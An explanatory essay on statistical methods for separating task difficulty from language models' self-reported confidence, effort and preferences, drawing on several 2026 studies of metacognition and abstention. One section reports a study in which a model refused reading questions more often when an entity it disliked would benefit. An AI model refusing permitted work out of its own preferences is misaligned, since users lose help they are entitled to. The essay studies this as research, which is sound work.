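| Difficulty with predictor (a) | Difficulty with outcome (b) | Raw r | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| -.40 | -.30 | .12 | .00 |
| -.40 | -.30 | .06 | -.07 |
| .40 | -.30 | .02 | .16 |

The first row is the example above, where difficulty produces the whole association. In the second row, difficulty alone would again produce a correlation of .12, but the raw correlation is only .06. The numerator is .06 - .12, or -.06, and the denominator is .874, which gives -.07. So among equally difficult tasks, the model does slightly worse when it is more confident.

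The pattern in the third row requires a predictor that rises with difficulty. For example, a model might say it takes more care over hard tasks but still solve fewer of them. Difficulty alone would then produce a correlation of -.12 between care and success. The raw correlation of .02 hides an association of .16 among equally difficult tasks. Someone who saw only the raw correlation would probably conclude that care makes no difference.

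### When to adjust for difficulty

Adjusting for difficulty is right when difficulty is a confounder. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model works better on tasks it prefers. If the model prefers hard tasks and fails at them more often, difficulty lowers the correlation between preference and success. The partial correlation, which controls for difficulty, is then the better estimate of how preference affects success.

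A self-report may instead be meant to track difficulty. Someone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check wants it to fall on hard tasks. In the opening example, checking the low-confidence answers would catch more mistakes than checking a random selection, because more of the low-confidence answers come from hard tasks. The partial correlation of zero would make these useful ratings look worthless. Difficulty influences the same two measures as it does when it is a confounder, but this user has a different question. The partial correlation shows only whether confidence adds anything to an estimate of difficulty that the user already has.

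Measured difficulty can also be a consequence of the model's behaviour. Suppose a model puts less effort into tasks it dislikes, and researchers measure difficulty by how often it fails in the same runs. If preference correlates at -.40 with this measure, and the measure correlates at -.30 with the quality of the final answers, preference can have a real effect of .12 on quality that works entirely through effort. Controlling for measured difficulty reduces the correlation between preference and quality to zero, as it would if difficulty were a confounder, because the three correlations are the same in both cases. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from these correlations alone and have to know how and when they measured difficulty.

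Adjusting for a consequence can even create an association. Suppose researchers use response length as a sign of difficulty. If length has a correlation of .40 with self-rated thoroughness and .30 with the number of errors, and thoroughness and errors are uncorrelated, adjusting for length gives a partial correlation of -.14 between them, which would make thoroughness seem to prevent errors.

A measure of difficulty can depend on what the researcher is testing. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The models solved fewer of the problems that contained the passage, but when asked only to judge difficulty, they rated those versions about 0.2 points easier on a ten-point scale (p = .071). Adjusting for these ratings could have removed part of the passage's effect or distorted it, so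 Akimitsu used only each model's rating of the version without the passage.

### What imperfect adjustment leaves behind

Even where adjusting is right, it works fully only if researchers measure difficulty accurately. Suppose difficulty alone produces the r of .12, but the researchers' difficulty score has a reliability of .6. Random error multiplies its correlations with the other measures by √.6, so -.40 becomes -.31 and -.30 becomes -.23. Their product is only .072. The partial correlation is then

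(.12 - .072) / √((1 - .096)(1 - .054)) = .05

With 5,000 independent observations, the standard error is about .014, so this result is 3.7 standard errors from zero. The researchers could truthfully report that confidence predicts success after controlling for their difficulty score, even though true difficulty explains the whole association. Statisticians call the association that remains after this adjustment residual confounding.

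| Reliability of the difficulty score | Partial correlation, when the true one is zero | Observations at which it becomes significant |
|---|---|---|
| .9 | .014 | about 21,000 |
| .8 | .027 | about 5,400 |
| .6 | .052 | about 1,430 |
| .3 | .087 | about 510 |

The psychologists Westfall and Yarkoni found in 2016 that false claims of this kind are especially likely when samples are large and measures are moderately reliable. More data reduce random error in the estimated correlation but not the error in each task's difficulty score.

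Researchers who know the reliability of the difficulty score can correct for it by dividing the observed product of the two correlations with difficulty by that reliability. Here, .072 divided by .6 is .12, which equals the raw correlation, so nothing remains of the association. If the reliability is unknown, researchers can divide the observed product by the raw correlation to find the reliability at which the association would disappear. If that value is .6 and the difficulty score is probably about that reliable, the adjusted result is weak evidence of anything beyond difficulty. A value of .1 makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, because the score would have to be very unreliable.

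### Difficulty as another model rates it

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked whether models could predict their own mistakes better by rating something other than confidence. Twelve models worked on 38 kinds of task in eight domains, including coding, mathematics and multilingual questions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, ability and four other aspects of its performance from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort and ability usually distinguished right from wrong answers at least as well as confidence ratings did.

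To check whether the self-ratings only reflected difficulty, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models, rate how hard each question would be for a language model and for a typical college graduate. They then used logistic regression to predict whether an answer was correct from a self-rating and one or both difficulty ratings.

The table shows the coefficients, averaged over the 12 models. A coefficient of -.74 means one extra standard deviation of self-rated effort roughly halves the odds of a correct answer. The first column of coefficients adjusts for prompt and response length but not for difficulty.

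| Self-rating | Tasks | Adjusted for length | Difficulty for language models | Difficulty for graduates | Both difficulty ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Standard | -.74 | -.27 | -.41 | -.27 |
| Ability | Standard | .57 | .23 | .34 | .23 |
| Confidence | Standard | .58 | .24 | .35 | .25 |
| Effort | Hard | -.78 | -.25 | -.15 | -.14 |
| Ability | Hard | .82 | .35 | .39 | .33 |
| Confidence | Hard | 1.04 | .40 | .43 | .36 |

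Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that ratings such as effort and ability largely keep their predictive value after adjustment for difficulty. On the standard tasks, all three ratings in the table remained significant for most models. On the hard tasks, effort was significant for only half the models after adjustment for both difficulty ratings, and confidence was significant for only half after adjustment for the rating of difficulty for language models.

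However, adding both difficulty ratings to the regression makes the coefficients 57% to 82% smaller than with length alone, leaving 18% to 43% of their size. In the invented example, difficulty produced the whole association, and an adjustment with a reliability of .6 still left about 43% of it. The comparison is rough because these are logistic coefficients, but the results are compatible with self-ratings that reflect only a sense of how hard the question is, and also with self-ratings that reflect some real knowledge of the answer's quality. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that one model's ratings may not reflect true difficulty, and suggest combining several raters or asking people.

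Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, with a rank correlation of -.45 on the standard tasks and -.25 on the hard ones. A fixed property of the tasks can't explain a difference between models, so the models seem to be reporting more than such a property. But a large model could know that it finds most questions easy without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

If the aim is just to predict mistakes, whether the effort ratings follow difficulty matters only when a difficulty rating is already available. McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how well a statistical model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and .2 already counts as an excellent fit. On the standard tasks, effort ratings raised it by .088 beyond length but by only .0075 beyond the two difficulty ratings. Someone who can have another model rate each question's difficulty would therefore gain little from asking about effort.

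### Difficulty for people, for other models and for the same model

People's ratings of a task's difficulty can't be a consequence of how the tested model behaved. However, what is hard for people may be easy for a model. The results for the standard tasks fit this, since adjusting for difficulty for graduates removed less of the self-ratings' coefficients than adjusting for difficulty for language models. On the hard tasks, though, adjusting for difficulty for graduates removed more of the coefficient for effort. Claude also had to guess the ratings for graduates, and actual graduates might have given different ones.

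The success rate of other models on a task approximates how hard the tested model finds it, but misses any difficulty peculiar to that model, such as a gap in its training data. If the model correctly reports low confidence on tasks affected by that gap, the result would count as an association beyond difficulty. Counting it this way is reasonable if the question is whether models know their own weaknesses.

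Asking the tested model to rate difficulty gives a weak measure of it. In Akimitsu's study, models rated each problem's difficulty without solving it, and these ratings correlated at only -.185 with their success on the clean versions. Success was 67% and 68% in the two quarters that the models rated easiest, 59% in the third and 38% in the hardest. Because success barely changes across the easier half and then falls steeply, a straight-line adjustment would miss part of the difficulty that the ratings do capture.

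The tested model's own success rate on each question is a stronger measure of difficulty, provided it comes from separate runs. If it includes the answers under study, it contains part of the outcome. Even with separate runs, adjusting for it is a demanding test, because it removes any association that arises only from confidence tracking the model's usual success on a question. Confidence can then predict success only by distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

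### Choosing whether to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used such a success rate to study when models decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence. GPT-4o then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose 56.6% of the time. To measure difficulty, the researchers ran each question another 20 times with the options in different orders, and they counted how often GPT-4o was right.

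Difficulty is a possible confounder here because the researchers wanted to know whether the model uses its confidence to decide when to abstain. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of .106 for abstention, and difficulty alone gave .019. With both in the regression, the effect of difficulty was just short of significance (p = .053).

Difficulty is unlikely to have produced the association between confidence and abstention. A confounder can't produce a correlation stronger than its own correlation with the outcome, and difficulty predicted abstention much less well than confidence did. Measurement error could explain that gap only if the difficulty score had a reliability below about .2. A score averaged over 20 runs would have a reliability of about .69 even if two runs on the same question correlated at only .10.

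In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. They asked the same 1,000 questions at each of 11 thresholds, for 11,000 trials. Adding confidence to a regression that already included the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from .11 to .24. With all predictors included, the standardised coefficient was 1.09 for confidence and .05 for difficulty.

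A coefficient of .05 could be significant in a dataset of this size. If the trials were independent, its standard error would be at least 2/√11,000, or .019, which puts the coefficient at most about 2.6 standard errors from zero. But all 11 trials of a question share one difficulty score, so clustering could inflate the variance by a factor of up to 11, leaving the coefficient about 0.8 standard errors from zero. Confidence was more than 34 standard errors from zero assuming independence, and would still be about 10 away with the same inflation. Difficulty adds almost nothing to the prediction, whether or not its p-value is below 5%.

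Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These self-reports were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped predict abstention in all four models when the regression included the probabilities, difficulty and other features of the questions.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models can detect their likely errors without asking them for their confidence. Ackerman first recorded how 17 models answered a set of questions. Each model then played a game in which it was shown how well a simulated teammate had done on 50 questions. For each question after that, the model chose whether to answer or pass it to the teammate. A model that can detect its likely errors should pass the questions it got wrong before.

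Ackerman calculated partial correlations of passing with earlier success and with the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over the possible answers. He adjusted both for an estimate of each question's difficulty and for other surface cues. The strongest partial correlations were about .3 to .5. Results varied between sets of questions, so these maximums overstate what a typical model can do. Surface cues also influenced the models' choices, sometimes in place of their own uncertainty.

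Ackerman accepts that he couldn't eliminate surface cues completely, but residual confounding explains a partial correlation of .30 much less easily than one of .05. If difficulty were the only link between the two measures and the estimate of it had a reliability of .6, difficulty would have to correlate at about .72 with each measure to produce a partial correlation of .30.

### A weak correlation between difficulty and refusals

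In the UK AI Security Institute's study, some models refused reading questions more or less often depending on which entity would benefit from a correct answer. Models may also refuse hard questions more often, so Slama and colleagues examined whether difficulty confounded this result. They compared the number of failed attempts with the model's accuracy on the same questions when the prompt mentioned no entity. The rank correlations were -.09 for Model C, -.06 for Model E and -.02 (not significant) for Model D. They concluded that difficulty was not the main cause of refusals.

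The correlation between difficulty and refusals is good evidence about what causes refusals in general, but it doesn't test for confounding. Difficulty can produce an association between preference and refusals only if it correlates with both. Even a correlation of -.09 between difficulty and refusals could produce one if the questions for disliked entities were harder, whereas a correlation of -.90 would not if they were equally hard.

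The -.09 is also small only by comparison with a correlation from another level, the .69 between Model C's preferences and its refusals across entities. If entities accounted for 1% of the variance in failed attempts (an invented figure), the .69 would correspond to a correlation of about .07 across individual questions. Difficulty would then be slightly more closely related to refusals than preference is.

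The study's design rules out confounding by difficulty more convincingly than the correlations do. Slama and colleagues drew 500 questions at random and ran them three times for each entity. If every entity got all 500, difficulty is uncorrelated with preference, as in the accuracy test, so the product ab is zero however strongly difficulty affects refusals.

Model C's stated reasons for refusing are also better explained by preference than by difficulty. For less-preferred entities, it was more likely to say that it didn't support the entity or that answering would be cheating, and less likely to say that the question was impossible. If harder questions had caused the extra refusals, one would expect it to call the question impossible more often.

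Difficulty can still matter when every entity gets the same questions. A model might refuse for disliked entities only when a question is hard. The average association would then be too large for easy questions and too small for hard ones. Researchers could check for this by comparing the effect of preference on easy and hard questions. They should measure difficulty by the model's accuracy when no entity is mentioned, because the entity can't have affected it.

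### Difficulty and freedom in task preferences

Difficulty is harder to separate from other features when tasks differ in many ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes which of 3,600 tasks the model prefers. Most were modelled on real requests, and the rest included harmful tasks and tasks that let the model choose the topic. Anthropic showed the model pairs of tasks, asked it to complete the one it preferred, and turned its choices into an Elo score for each task. Another language model rated every task on seven dimensions, including difficulty, harmlessness and agency.

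Harmlessness, helpfulness and difficulty were the strongest predictors of preference across the models tested. Of these models, Mythos Preview's preferences had the strongest correlation with difficulty, and only its preferences had a significant positive correlation with agency. One might conclude that it likes both hard problems and deciding for itself what to do.

Difficulty alone could produce the second result. With 3,600 independent tasks, a correlation of about .033 is statistically significant. If difficulty had a correlation of .30 with preference and .11 with agency (both invented figures), it would produce a correlation of .033 between preference and agency even if agency had no effect on the model's preferences. A task with no fixed topic may well be harder than a simple factual question, so a correlation of .11 between difficulty and agency is plausible.

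Adjusting for difficulty with a partial correlation wouldn't settle whether difficulty produces, hides or reverses the association. If agency makes a task harder, the adjustment would remove some of agency's effect. The same judge also rated agency and difficulty, so a general impression that a task is interesting might raise both scores.

The judge's difficulty ratings correlated at .76 with novelty and .83 with complexity. Complexity therefore accounts for 69% of the variance in difficulty, which makes it hard to tell whether the model prefers tasks for their difficulty or their complexity. Anthropic doesn't try to separate the two, and interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones.

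Changing the tasks gives better evidence. Mythos Preview liked inventing languages, and Anthropic found that it liked inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology just as much. When the language task required only a simple vocabulary list, the model liked it much less. The subject stayed roughly the same, so an interest in languages can't explain the drop. But the simpler version was probably easier, less novel and less open-ended, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

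Eleos AI Research, an outside group, tested two earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Among harmless tasks, the model's reported preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. Complexity seems to contribute to this gap, since the model tended to report preferring complex tasks but did not choose them over simple ones. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding, though differences in the tasks, prompts and model versions may explain the discrepancy.

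If complexity raises the reports but is uncorrelated with the choices, it weakens the association between them only slightly. With a correlation of .40 between complexity and the reports, comparing equally complex tasks would raise r by only 9%. Complexity could hide much more of the association if the model chose simple tasks over complex ones, as in the example where r rose from .02 to .16.

### Designs that make adjustment unnecessary

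Researchers don't have to measure difficulty if they compare cases in which it is the same. In Akimitsu's experiment, which had 45,402 scored responses, adding an irrelevant passage lowered the success rate by 12.4 percentage points. Adjusting for the average success rate on each problem changed that estimate only to 12.3 points, but raised the share of variance explained from 10% to 38% because the problems varied so much in difficulty. Without the passage, success rates on individual problems ranged from under 1% to almost 99%.

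The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about -.12, the same size as the one that difficulty alone produced in the opening example. Difficulty can't have produced this one, because every problem appeared equally often with and without the passage.

Difficulty still affected the size of the estimate. The passage reduced success by 17.6 points on the problems that a model rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those it rated hardest. A model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the passage is added. The model never solved the problem in 20% of model-problem pairs, and excluding these pairs raised the average loss from 12.6 to 17.1 points. A test with many impossible or trivial tasks can therefore make a strong influence look very small.

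Missing answers can also undo the balance. Slama and colleagues obtained valid answers in more than 90% of trials, but the missing ones could still matter because the difference in accuracy is only 0.6 points. Suppose a model would answer 89% of questions correctly for every entity, but for the entities it dislikes, it gives no usable answer to 5% of the questions. If it would have got only 70% of those right, its accuracy on the rest is 90%, so it appears one point more accurate for the entities it dislikes. Akimitsu lost only 198 of 45,600 responses, spread evenly over the conditions.

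When researchers control the predictor, such as the entity in a prompt or an added passage, they can give every condition the same tasks so that difficulty doesn't differ between conditions. They can also assign tasks to conditions at random, so that difficulty differs only by chance. They can't apply either method directly when the predictor is a self-report, because the model produces the report in response to the task, but they can change something that should influence the report.

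Kumaran and colleagues pushed the activations of Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence while it worked on 500 questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. Difficulty can't explain the change, since the questions were the same each time.

The experiment is less conclusive about confidence itself, because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Pushing the model towards high confidence might therefore reduce abstention directly, even if it didn't change how sure the model was of its answer.

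For ordinary self-reports, the closest equivalent is to compare models within each task. If 25 models rate their confidence on the same 400 tasks, subtracting each task's average confidence and performance removes any difficulty that affects all the models equally. Difficulty doesn't have to be measured, so measurement error can't leave part of it behind. Subtracting each model's own averages as well removes differences in general ability and usual confidence. The remaining correlation shows whether a model is more confident than usual on the tasks it does particularly well.

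Adjusting for how hard each task is for all models gives a strict test of self-knowledge. It understates how useful the confidence ratings are for finding mistakes, because it discards their information about which tasks are hard for everyone. It also doesn't remove difficulties that only some models share. If several models lack the same training data, they may all fail at certain tasks and all report low confidence there. That low confidence is some evidence of self-knowledge, though the models may have learned only that questions on some topics are risky.

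Researchers can also run one model many times on the same task and check whether it is more confident in the runs where it succeeds. This holds constant both the task's difficulty and the model's particular weaknesses. But tasks that the model always solves or always fails offer no such comparison, so the result describes only tasks with mixed outcomes, and a set of 400 tasks may provide far fewer useful comparisons than the number of runs suggests.
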